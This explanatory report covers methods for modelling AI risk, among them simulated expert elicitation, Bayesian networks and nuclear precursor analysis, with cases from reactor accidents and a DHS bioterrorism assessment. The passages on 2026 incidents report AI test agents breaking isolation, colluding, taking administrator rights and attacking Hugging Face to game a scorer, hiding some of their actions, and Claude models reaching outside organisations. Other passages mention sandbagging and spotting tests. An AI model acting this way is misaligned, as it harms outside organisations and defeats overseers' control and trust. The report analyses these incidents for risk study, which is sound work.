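| Increase in total risk | Much smaller, sometimes by more than a factor of ten |
| Disagreement within the group | Less |

The totals differ so much because the factors multiply. If the simulated experts' figures for attackers, attempts and damage were each 60% lower, their total would be about 94% lower, even with the same chance of success.

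The smaller disagreement among the simulated experts may not reflect real certainty, because all five run on the same model and share its mistakes. For some factors, the simulated experts also made the logical error of giving a lower estimate for an AI system that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

The human experts were not a reliable standard either. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the baseline value, which the expert had apparently ignored. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people should if they know their colleagues disagree. The correlation averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence.

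Eight of the nine models therefore depend on simulated experts, who gave much lower totals than human experts in the only direct comparison. If the same gap exists in the other scenarios, human experts would have estimated larger increases there too. But the comparison covered only one scenario and nine people, which is little evidence for a general pattern, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

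*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds a concern about circularity, since the estimates come from the kind of AI system whose dangers the risk model is meant to measure. A more capable system might recognise how its answers will be used and bias them. Policymakers may also distrust such estimates even if they are accurate.

### Tracing pathways from both ends

A team that starts with a list of known attacks can easily miss a harm that isn't on it. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this problem in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Probabilistic risk assessment is the engineering practice of listing accident sequences, estimating their frequencies and adding them up. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one, so their version for AI gives up some detail to cover more kinds of harm.

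They sort the features of an AI system and its surroundings into four categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology
- affordances, meaning the tools, access and conditions that let the system act
- impact domains, the parts of society or nature that it could harm

Assessors trace pathways forward from the first three categories to a possible harm, which can reveal unexpected uses of a capability. They also work backward from a harm to the features that would make it possible, which can reveal that a serious harm needs only one more feature, such as access to a payment system.

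Assessors look for pathways to harm by imagining one feature at a time at the highest level plausible for that system, while holding the others fixed. They also consider how the system could cause harm by succeeding at a dangerous task or failing at a useful one. Success and failure can combine, for example when a system misunderstands its safety instructions and then competently plans and carries out something unsafe.

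Wisakanto and colleagues report likelihood and severity in bands because they think exact probabilities would be misleading without historical data. As Murray and colleagues describe the framework, it has a ten-level scale and uses this formula for likelihood:

*P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)*

Giving each probability as a range shows how uncertain the final estimate is. If an assessor puts the first probability between 10% and 100%, and each of the other two between 1% and 10%, their product lies between 0.001% and 1%, a thousandfold difference.

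They are less useful for comparing safety measures. In the earlier example of the company with AI agents, the frequency of the worst outcome stayed between 0.01 and 0.1 a year with either safety measure or neither. An assessment that treated that range as a single band would show no benefit from either measure. Murray and colleagues also warn that the broad search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

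### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph in which arrows run from variables to the variables they affect. Each variable has a table with its probability for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Suppose there is a 30% chance (an invented number) that a criminal group has an AI tool that helps with two steps of an attack.

| Step | With the tool | Without it | Overall |
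|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 50% | 10% | 22% |
| Avoiding detection | 60% | 20% | 32% |
| Both | 30% | 2% | 10.4% |

Multiplying the two overall figures gives 7%, which is too low because the same tool helps with both steps. An event tree would give the right answer if the analyst knew that groups who get in avoid detection 47% of the time. The network lets the analyst calculate that 47%, because getting in is evidence that the group has the tool.

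Analysts can also update the network with new evidence. Suppose they receive an intelligence report that the group has the tool, and that such a report would appear 80% of the time if the group had it and 20% of the time if it did not. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the group has the tool rises from 30% to 63%, and the chance that an attack passes both steps rises from 10% to about 20%. If a regulator had decided to act once the chance of an attack passing both steps reached 15%, the report would be enough to trigger action.

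Krystal Jackson and colleagues proposed this use of Bayesian networks in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026). According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their network contains the variables that determine whether a cyber threat crosses a threshold for action, such as pausing a release or requiring an audit. Safeguards and defences are separate variables in the network, so an analyst can examine what happens when attackers and defenders both improve. These influences are hard to represent in a single chain of attack steps because they can affect several steps at once.

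The nine cyber models are also Bayesian networks, but simpler ones. Benchmark scores feed into the factors, and experts judge each attack step assuming the previous one succeeded. This shortcut works if completing a step guarantees that all the earlier ones succeeded. But Murray and colleagues note that real attackers may reorder or repeat steps, and then the shortcut can give the wrong answer.

More detailed networks have their own limits. A variable with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 8 combinations, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Experts can't estimate that many carefully, and there are few records to use instead. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a network can't directly show that successful attacks lead firms to improve their defences, which makes later attacks less successful. Analysts can get around this by repeating the variables for each month or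 year, but they then need many more probabilities.

### Capabilities that rise together

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the weaknesses of these methods. Murray, Wisakanto and Krystal Jackson helped write it, so many of the objections come from people who build such models.

Most current models treat their parameters as independent, but an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each has either a 40% or an 80% chance of success, with equal probability. If these chances vary independently, the average chance that the whole attack succeeds is about 8%. If they are either all 40% or all 80%, it is about 17%. The chance that all five steps are at 80% rises even more, from 3% to 50%.

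Measuring the correlations between parameters takes a lot of work. The number of pairs that could be correlated grows from ten in a model with five parameters to 45 in a model with ten. Experts would have to estimate most of these correlations with little data, and their estimates could add more uncertainty than they remove. These problems are a strong practical reason to use few parameters.

The cyber models solve part of the problem. Experts estimate each step assuming a given benchmark score, so a higher score can raise the estimates for all the steps together. But experts may misjudge what the score means in practice, and if they do, their estimates will probably be wrong in the same direction at every step.

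The score itself could also be too low, either because the testers did not bring out everything the system can do or because the system deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Every estimate that depends on the score would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other parameter if a model included it. They also leave out the link between an attack's success rate and the number of attackers, although more people will probably attempt an attack that works more often.

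### Test scores and real attacks

Benchmarks don't measure how often people succeed in causing harm. Workshop participants also worried that AI systems may recognise when they are being tested, that developers may tailor systems to a benchmark, and that laboratories report results in different ways. Wisakanto and colleagues add that a system that fails a test may still have the capability, because the testers may not have found how to bring it out.

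The phishing scenario has the largest increase at the 2025 level but one of the weakest links to the capability tests. Phishing works by deceiving people, and neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests that skill, so the experts had to guess a system's ability to deceive from its ability to solve technical problems.

Workshop participants thought that testers should design benchmarks for particular scenarios, and some thought that risk models rely heavily on expert judgement partly because the tests are poor. They also suggested checking parts of a model against experiments. For example, researchers could run an uplift study to measure how much an AI system helps novices with one step, then compare the result with the model's estimate. Murray and colleagues want to publish such estimates before the studies begin, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

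Real attacks may offer another check. One of the ransomware models implies that each attacker will make many more attempts once AI systems can complete every BountyBench task, and the increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. Finding no increase would be evidence against the model, but if there were one, the companies would still have to separate the effect of AI from other changes in crime and defence.

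### Detail and false precision

Splitting a step into smaller ones makes it easier to match each part to a benchmark and to find the step where a defence would do the most good, but it also makes it easier to leave something out. For example, an expert who estimates the chance that a state will break into a network can allow for methods nobody has listed. If the model includes only two named methods, its estimate leaves out all the others.

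The usual way to account for routes a model omits is to add a "leak" probability, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues set the leak probability to zero for simplicity, which lowers the estimated chance of success if other routes exist.

Experts may also imagine different attacks when they answer questions about small steps. One may think of a quick theft and another of a slow, careful one, so their combined answers can describe an attack that none of them had in mind.

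For these reasons, many workshop participants doubted that the available data justify very detailed models. More detail can give a false sense of accuracy, because the result may depend heavily on numbers with little evidence behind them. If changing the inputs within plausible limits moves the answer from $10 million to $500 million, reporting it as $47.3 million is misleading. Participants preferred to combine several weak sources of evidence and aim for the right order of magnitude.

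### Using several models

Workshop participants expected the field to need many models, partly because different decisions require different kinds of estimate. A regulator deciding whether an AI system is too dangerous to release needs a cautious upper estimate of the risk. A rough estimate of each defence's effect may be enough to decide which one to fund first, even if the model omits many scenarios and so gives only a lower bound on the total risk.

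Another reason is that analysts can compare models built on different assumptions. If the results agree, the differing assumptions probably matter little, and if they disagree, analysts know which ones to investigate. Weather forecasters also average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. AI risk modellers can't yet do this for catastrophes, because none of their models has a record of predicting them.

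*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggests checking whether the models rank interventions in the same order, which may matter more for decisions than whether their totals match. Suppose expected damage is $10 million a year in one model and $100 million in another, but in both, stronger passwords prevent more damage than staff training. A company can then prioritize stronger passwords over training without knowing which total is right.

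This agreement is good evidence only if the models are really different. Two teams that use the same benchmarks and simulated experts could agree on a wrong order. A shared ranking also doesn't show whether the best option is worth its price. If stronger passwords cost $20 million a year and halved the damage, they would save $50 million in the second model but only $5 million in the first.

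## Checking trees against accidents in nuclear power and AI

Unlike AI risk modellers, nuclear engineers can check their trees against real accidents. Since 1975 they have published estimates of how often reactor cores will be damaged, and several cores have melted in that time.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) was the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes earlier failures to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American reactors, published alarming estimates of the damage from a worst-case accident but had no realistic figure for its probability, and some of the experts it consulted refused to give one. In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophe between 1 in 100 million and 1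 in 10 quadrillion a year. The commission found these figures impossibly optimistic and attributed much of the error to common-cause failures.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the new study from 1972 with a team of more than 50. They examined two plants, Surry and Peach Bottom, and tried to identify every important accident sequence. Their event trees began with events such as a leak or a loss of outside power, and they used fault trees to estimate how likely the safety systems were to fail. The team then estimated how much radioactive material would escape and whom it would harm.

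Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) put the study's estimate at about 0.005 core-melt accidents a year for a fleet of 100 reactors in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*. This is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). The study estimated that accidents were more frequent than many engineers had expected, but that most would do less harm. The final version, which the NRC published in October 1975, concluded that the risks to the public were comparatively small. Its executive summary compared these risks with those from hurricanes and plane crashes, for which there were far better records.

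In 1977 Congressman Morris Udall complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC appointed seven experts to review it, chaired by the physicist Hal Lewis. Their 1978 report praised the method and supported its use in regulation, but found that the study had understated its uncertainty, dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error, and considered only reactors running at full power. The committee could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low.

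The consulting firm Science Applications, Inc. was more confident. In its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, it judged that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. But it found the error ranges too narrow by a factor of 13, so it agreed with the committee's main criticism. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically.

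### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, pumps failed in a cooling circuit at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not work either, because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then it stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control panel indicated that the valve had closed. Misled by their instruments, the operators shut down pumps that the core needed, and part of the core melted. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, and the public received no significant dose.

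The Reactor Safety Study had foreseen this kind of accident. Before the study, engineers concentrated on large pipe breaks, in which the pressure drops and high-volume pumps can flood the core. In a small leak the pressure stays high, so operators need different pumps. The study found that small leaks mattered more than people had thought, and it correctly predicted that the containment would hold after severe core damage.

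The study had not accounted for operators misreading an instrument and turning off pumps they needed. An analyst who lists the ways a pump can break may easily overlook someone switching off a working one. Three Mile Island's reactor also came from a different manufacturer than Surry's and had a different steam generator design, so the study's trees did not describe it exactly.

The accident is a weaker test of the estimated frequency. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* estimates that American reactors had operated for about 400 reactor-years by then, and finds the accident consistent with WASH-1400's probability for a release of that kind. The estimate for core melts fits less well, because at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in 400 reactor-years is only 2%.

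However, any calculation made just after an accident will make the estimate look too low. By the time Siu and colleagues wrote, American reactors of the same general type had run for about 3,840 reactor-years without a second core-damage accident. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one accident in that time is about 17%, so one accident is not very surprising. If the true rate had been a twelfth of the estimate, as Science Applications thought most likely, the chance would have been under 2% even over the longer period.

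### Predicted and observed core damage

The dispute returned in March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to three core melts at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Several researchers estimated accident rates by dividing the number of past accidents by the number of reactor-years. Siu and colleagues collected these estimates, and the table's last column is calculated from the figures they list.

| Reactors counted | Damaged cores | Reactor-years | Per 10,000 reactor-years |
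|---|---|---|---|
| World, including early and experimental reactors | 11 | 14,400 | 7.6 |
| World, without the doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 3.9 |
| World, only accidents with the highest international severity rating | 4 | 14,500 | 2.8 |
| World, only boiling-water reactors with containments like those at Fukushima | 3 | 1,900 | 15.8 |
| United States, light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 2.6 |

Recent risk assessments for 61 American reactors gave rates between 0.04 and 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, with an average of about 0.5. The rate in the second row of the table is about eight times that average.

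Critics took the gap as evidence that the assessments were unrealistic. If every reactor in the world had matched the American average, the expected number of accidents in 15,400 reactor-years would have been about 0.8. The six damaged cores in the second row came from four accidents, since one tsunami caused three of the melts. At the American average, the chance of four or more accidents is below 1%.

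Siu and colleagues, who wrote for the NRC and defend its use of the method, reject the comparison because it treats all reactors as interchangeable. Estimates for American plants alone differ more than tenfold, and the Chernobyl reactor was very different from any of them. Plants have also changed over the decades, partly because of earlier accidents, so the historical rate includes plants that differ from those current estimates describe.

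The timing explains part of the gap. Assessments from the 1990s gave an average rate of about 1 accident per 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the expected number of accidents worldwide would have been 1.5, and the chance of four or more would have been about 7%. The American record can't settle the question either, because it contains only one accident. Siu and colleagues' 90% range for the American rate runs from 0.1 to 8 per 10,000 reactor-years, which includes the assessments' average and every rate in the table except the one for boiling-water reactors like those at Fukushima.

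But if analysts can learn little about one plant from another's record, as this defence implies, experience can hardly confirm the estimate for any one plant, and confidence in it has to come from the tree. Repairs after an accident also close a path that people now know about but leave the unlisted paths open. Siu and colleagues accept that a large gap should prompt analysts to re-examine their models. They also note that the published ranges, which typically span a factor of ten or more, usually leave out errors in the model and scenarios beyond its scope.

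The critics also complained that the assessments had not predicted the Fukushima accident. After the earthquake, emergency power came on as planned, and then the tsunami knocked it out. The Reactor Safety Study had identified a total loss of power as an important accident sequence, but had not estimated how often earthquakes or other outside events would cause core damage. As at Three Mile Island, engineers knew the general kind of accident but had not worked out how it would begin.

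Analysts have also found gaps in the trees without waiting for an accident. In 1990 a French study showed that under some conditions a reactor at low power or shut down could have a core-damage frequency comparable to that of one at full power. The 1975 study had left out the whole class of accidents at low power or shutdown.

The individual estimates in the trees have been more accurate than the totals. The NRC found that failure rates for selected components generally agreed with operating records. Estimates for whole safety systems were reasonably consistent with the records for four of the five types it checked, and there was too little data on the fifth. Early analysts used expert judgement to estimate how often some initiating events would occur, and those estimates turned out to be too high. This is good evidence that engineers can estimate the steps of a tree from experience, but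 it can't show that they have listed all the steps.

### Precursor analysis

Core melts are too rare to provide much data, but partial failures are common. The Lewis committee recommended studying these failures, and the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in summer 1979. The programme's first major report, on incidents from 1969 to 1979, appeared in 1982, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

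A precursor is a real incident that completed part of an accident sequence without reaching the accident. Plant operators report incidents to the NRC, and an analyst places each important one on an event tree. The analyst gives failures that happened a probability of 1. Safeguards that worked, or that weren't needed, keep their usual probability of failing, because they might have failed on another day. Multiplying the probabilities of the remaining steps gives the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance that the incident would have ended in core damage.

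Suppose a plant loses its main pumps and the first backup fails. Core damage would also require the second backup to fail (probability 0.01) and the operators to fail to restore cooling in time (probability 0.1). With these invented numbers, the conditional probability of core damage is 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The NRC counts an incident as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million. This incident is at 1,000 times that threshold, so it would rank as a serious one.

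The programme also covers faults that staff discover before anything goes wrong. Suppose the first backup was broken for 30 days, and the main pumps fail once in ten years on average. The chance of the main pumps failing during those 30 days is about 0.8%. If they had failed, the broken backup would have raised the chance of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. The fault therefore added about 8 in a million to the chance of core damage, so it also counts as a precursor.

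NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks incidents by these figures to show engineers which ones came closest to an accident. Analysts can also add the figures up. Twenty precursors over 400 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to core damage, would suggest a core-damage frequency of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, even if no core had been damaged.

The results still depend on the tree. Before 1979, an analyst using the Surry trees to assess a stuck relief valve would have left out the chance that operators would turn off the pumps, and so would have underestimated the danger.

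### AI agents that reached outside systems

In July 2026 two AI companies disclosed incidents that analysts could treat as precursors. In the larger one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main public accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research.

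On 8 July, OpenAI started a hacking test with tens of thousands of agents. They were supposed to work alone and without internet access, and some had impossible tasks. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that nobody had told them to carry out. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could pass without solving their tasks. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

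| Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| Blocking internet access | Failed during training in May, and again in July |
| Keeping agents apart | Failed during training in May, and again in July |
| Access controls on OpenAI's research systems | Failed, and agents gained administrator rights |
| Staff response to early warnings | A team saw forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related incident on 5 July did not know how serious it was |
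| Hugging Face's defences | Failed to keep the agents out |
| Cancelling stolen credentials | Worked, and was complete before OpenAI asked for it |
| OpenAI's security alerts | Worked on 19 July, after which staff began stopping the tests |
| Monitoring that OpenAI uses for its public products | Not fully in use during the tests |

The detail about the credentials comes from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the company's usual product safeguards would have detected the agents' behaviour. This is plausible, but Wijk and colleagues did not check the report's claims.

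An analyst applying precursor analysis would treat the failures in the table as certain and then ask what else would have had to happen for a much worse outcome. If the end state is the disruption of a critical service, such as a hospital network, the agents would have needed a reason to enter the network, a way past its defences, and enough time to do damage before anyone stopped them.

The agents' aim is a reason to think this was unlikely, since a hospital would have no information about how a test was scored. The timing is less reassuring, because the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers by 11 July, eight days before OpenAI's alert. Many of the agents stopped on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why. A built-in time limit would probably stop the next group too, but if these agents stopped by chance, the next group might keep going. An analyst would have to know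 which it was before estimating that branch's probability.

The agents' failures were also correlated, so the agents shouldn't be treated as hundreds of independent trials. An agent that found a way around a restriction could tell the others, so one failure quickly led to many. OpenAI had also deliberately reduced several safeguards at once to measure what the models could do, which gave failures in the tests a common cause.

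The July attack also had precursors. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team repaired and rebuilt the service, which inadvertently erased the agents' messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. Analysts doing a precursor analysis on 5 July would have asked what could still stop the agents from reaching an outside company, but they could have answered well only if they had known about the activity in May.

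The second disclosure came from Anthropic, whose Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to The State of AI, the earliest incidents took place in April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed them. The tests had not been kept separate from the outside world, and Anthropic had also failed to detect the incidents promptly. Its record-keeping did work, since staff could still find the incidents in the logs months later.

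### Why the incidents don't yield a probability

Anthropic found its three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. That rate is a poor guide to the risk of the next run, because many of the runs may have had no way of reaching the internet and so could not have produced an incident. If only 1,000 of them had an accidental route to the internet, the rate among those would be 3 in 1,000, which is 141 times higher.

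Analysts can't calculate even a rough rate for OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues say that tens of thousands of agents took part in the July test, but OpenAI removed some quantitative details from their report, and nobody has published a count of comparable runs in earlier training and testing. Analysts would also have to decide whether to count the attack as one event or 700, much as nuclear analysts have to decide whether to count Fukushima as one accident or three.

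Public incidents are also a biased sample. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic checked its logs because of OpenAI's disclosure. Companies that have not searched their logs may have had similar incidents without knowing it, so the true number may be higher than the public one. But companies rarely announce tests that pass without incident, so the public record can also make such failures look more common than they are.

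Even a detailed investigation can leave out important parts of an incident. OpenAI chose the period that Wijk and colleagues could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that knowing their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stood by their conclusions. They had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and they described those agents as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents under investigation had disguised some of their actions.

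The systems also change between incidents. OpenAI has since locked away the model mainly responsible and tightened its controls, so a rate from July would describe a model and safeguards it no longer uses. Siu and colleagues raise the same objection to worldwide reactor statistics, but it is stronger for AI. Reactor designs change over decades and mostly become safer, whereas AI companies release new models within months, and a more capable agent may get past safeguards that stopped the previous one.

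*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* adds that the nuclear method assumes analysts can identify most kinds of failure in advance, which is a poor fit for AI systems that work in open-ended settings and can hide their own errors. Reactor analysts failed to list an important operator error even though they had the plans of the plant, so AI analysts will probably miss more.

Better investigations could supply some of the missing numbers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to establish, among other things, which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes. Researchers could study the second question by rerunning the same agents many times in a sealed copy of the test, changing one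 condition at a time. This would give them measured frequencies for a few branches of the tree, as the NRC has for pumps and valves, but only for those agents and conditions.

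## Where event trees fit badly: adversaries, feedback and gradual change

Engineers can measure how often a pump fails and put the figure on a branch, because a pump doesn't adapt to exploit gaps in its maintenance, as a criminal might. Companies and governments also change their behaviour after an accident, and some harms build up over years without any event that an analyst could put at the start of a tree. In these cases a tree can mislead even if every number in it was right when the analyst wrote it down.

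### Bioterrorism as a series of chance events

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used an event tree for its first bioterrorism risk assessment, completed in January 2006, according to the National Academies. A presidential directive had called for regular assessments to guide spending on biodefence. The research contractor Battelle did the work, using a method from reactor safety. In slides that DHS (2008) later attached to a reply to its critics, a Battelle analyst called the translation from nuclear accidents to terrorism "in general straightforward".

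The tree divided an attack into 17 stages, from how often a group makes attempts to whether anyone detects the release. The authorities had a chance to stop or detect the attack at five stages, and the attackers made a choice at the other twelve, such as which of eight kinds of target to hit or which of 28 biological agents to use. Experts gave every option a probability, as they would for a valve that might stick. The largest tree for a single agent had 192,928 paths. DHS then ranked the 28 agents by expected deaths.

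At DHS's request, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, reviewed the assessment and published its report in 2008. The chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* gives the committee's main objection. The probabilities of the attackers' choices could depend on earlier stages of the tree, but not on what an attack would achieve. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than they had thought, the attackers in the model would choose it no more often than before. They also wouldn't react to new American defences. The committee argued that the analysis should calculate these probabilities instead of taking them as inputs.

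Five committee members made the same point in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), where they imagined experts using the method before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to planes as a weapon, multiplied these by the number of deaths, and judged the risk insignificant. This criticism of event trees goes too far, because any single plot should have a low probability and a tree adds up all the plots. The mistake would have been to estimate the attackers' choices without considering what they wanted, since people who want many deaths will favour the branches that lead to them.

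The committee also criticised how DHS reported its results. DHS divided each agent's risk by the total, so the 28 figures added up to 1. If a network of detectors cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, every published figure would stay the same, so the assessment couldn't show whether the detectors were worth buying. DHS replied that White House staff had wanted relative risks and that it could easily undo the division.

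Defenders also adapt. The committee found an error in the formula for the stage of the tree that covered repeated attacks. If each further attack succeeds with probability 0.9, the expected number of attacks before the authorities stop them is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, but the formula gave 1.25. DHS acknowledged the error but said it did not affect the ranking. Correcting the formula would leave a deeper problem, because the authorities would change their defences after the first attack they detected, and the 0.9 would no longer apply.

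### Attackers who change their route

As an example with invented numbers, suppose attackers can reach a target by two routes. The first succeeds with probability 0.10 and the second with probability 0.09. The table compares attackers who always use both routes equally often with attackers who always pick the better one.

| Defence | Risk if attackers use both routes equally | Risk if attackers pick the better route |
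|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 0.10 |
| Cut the first route to 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Cut the second route to 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Cut both routes to 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A tree with fixed probabilities gives the second and last rows the same score. If attackers switch routes, closing the first route lowers the risk by a tenth, while making both routes harder halves it. Closing the second route does not lower the risk at all, although the tree with fixed probabilities shows a 42% reduction.

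A wrong assumption about how opponents choose can reverse a comparison between safety measures, whereas a wrong starting frequency didn't affect the comparison in the earlier example of the company with AI agents. The wrong assumption is therefore a more serious error for anyone deciding what to fund. This error is also easy to make with AI misuse. If a company blocks one trick for getting past its model's refusals, attackers can try another trick or another company's model. Harm may then fall much less than the number of successes with the blocked trick.

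The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* describes three ways to model such opponents. The simplest turns the event tree into a decision tree of the same shape. Wherever the attackers have a choice, they take the option with the highest expected damage. Chance events, such as a failed production run, keep their probabilities.

In another model, the defender first makes investments that the attackers can see. The attackers then choose the most damaging attack that remains, and the defender limits the damage with what it has already bought. The defender looks for the investments that make this worst attack least harmful, which in the table is the row with the lowest figure in the last column.

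Game theory also covers defences that attackers can't see. Suppose the defender has one guard, who cuts the attackers' success rate to 1% on whichever route they watch. If the guard always watches the first route, attackers will eventually notice and use the second, which succeeds 9% of the time. If the guard picks a route at random each day and watches the first 53% of the time, both routes succeed about 5.2% of the time, and attackers gain nothing by switching. Solving the game also gives the probability that attackers choose each route, as the committee wanted. They use the first route 47% of the time, because any other mixture would let the guard do better by favouring one route.

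These models don't estimate the probability of an attack. The committee recommended removing the stage that estimated how often groups attempt one, which leaves only the expected damage if an attack happens. That is enough for a government to choose between two vaccines, but to choose between vaccines and flood defences it also needs to know how often attacks will happen.

### The case for attack probabilities

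DHS (2008) replied to a draft of the review. Its best argument was that real attackers don't know which choice will do the most damage. Even after years of modeling, the American government couldn't always predict the consequences of a biological attack, and terrorists were unlikely to do better. A realistic model would therefore have to use the consequences attackers *expect*, and there was even less information about those. DHS added that its intelligence analysts had already considered the attackers' aims when estimating the probabilities.

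The committee had accepted that its approach was cautious. If attackers want something other than the greatest number of deaths, the defender will do better than the model predicts. The true figures probably lie between those in the table's two columns. Attackers who correctly identify the better route 70% of the time would succeed with probability 0.097 before the defender closes the first route and 0.066 afterwards. Closing the route cuts the risk by about a third, compared with nearly half in the fixed tree and a tenth against perfectly informed attackers.

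Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, two risk analysts whose note DHS attached to its reply, defended event trees more generally. They argued that every probability depends on current knowledge, so analysts can estimate attack probabilities for today's defences and estimate them again when the defences change. This works in the two-route example, where an analyst who closes the first route and moves all the attackers to the second gets the correct answer of 0.09. The argument is much stronger for small trees like that one than for the tree DHS built in 2006, which needed thousands of probabilities for each agent. Nobody could ask experts to redo those for every defence under consideration.

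Ezell and von Winterfeldt also asked seven specialists in risk and decision analysis for their views. Five agreed that event trees were useful for terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to add other methods without dropping probabilities. DHS had commissioned the exercise, and the specialists didn't necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so their answers are weak evidence of whether that assessment was sound.

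The two sides disagreed less than their argument suggests. The final review recommended modelling intelligent adversaries in addition to using event trees, though it advised against relying on the 2006 assessment in its existing form. DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt the recommendations it considered credible and substantiated. A short tree is also a useful baseline to compare with a game model. If both rank the defences in the same order, the attackers' intelligence matters little for that decision, but if the rankings differ, the choice depends on how well attackers can observe and adapt.

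### Feedback between competition and safety

An event tree can't represent a feedback loop, because its branches only run forward. For example, competition may lead AI companies to cut their testing, which causes more incidents. Those incidents then affect competition. They might frighten customers and regulators into demanding more testing, or cost companies so much money that they hurry even more.

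Jay Forrester developed system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s to model feedback loops. The analyst describes a system as stocks, which are quantities that build up or run down, and flows, which are the rates at which they change. A stock might be the number of poorly tested AI systems in use, and a flow might be the number that companies release each month. The flows depend on the current stocks, and a computer calculates both one month at a time.

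A small model with invented numbers shows why the feedback loop matters. There are 10 incidents in the first year, and competition alone raises the number by 20% a year. In one version, companies respond to incidents with more testing, so each incident above 10 reduces the next year's total by half an incident. In another, incidents make companies rush, so each incident above 10 adds a tenth of an incident to the next year's total.

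| Response to incidents | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 14.4 | 62 |
| More testing | 12 | 13.4 | 16 |
| More haste | 12 | 14.6 | 95 |

All three versions agree in the first year, but their final numbers differ by a factor of six. After two years, an analyst with real records could hardly tell 14.4 from 14.6. By the time the analyst can tell which version is right, it may be too late to change course. The main weakness of system dynamics for AI is that the strength of each loop is usually a guess, and small differences in the guess grow over time.

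System dynamics usually treats all companies as one average company. Agent-based simulation instead gives each actor its own rules and lets the actors respond to one another. ("Agent" here means any simulated actor, such as a company or a voter, not an AI agent.) Suppose ten companies each test their models for 12 weeks, and each is willing to match the shortest testing time among its rivals. If one company cuts its testing to four weeks, the other nine soon follow. A model that tracked only the average would show the first cut as a fall from 12 weeks to 11.2 and could easily miss the other nine.

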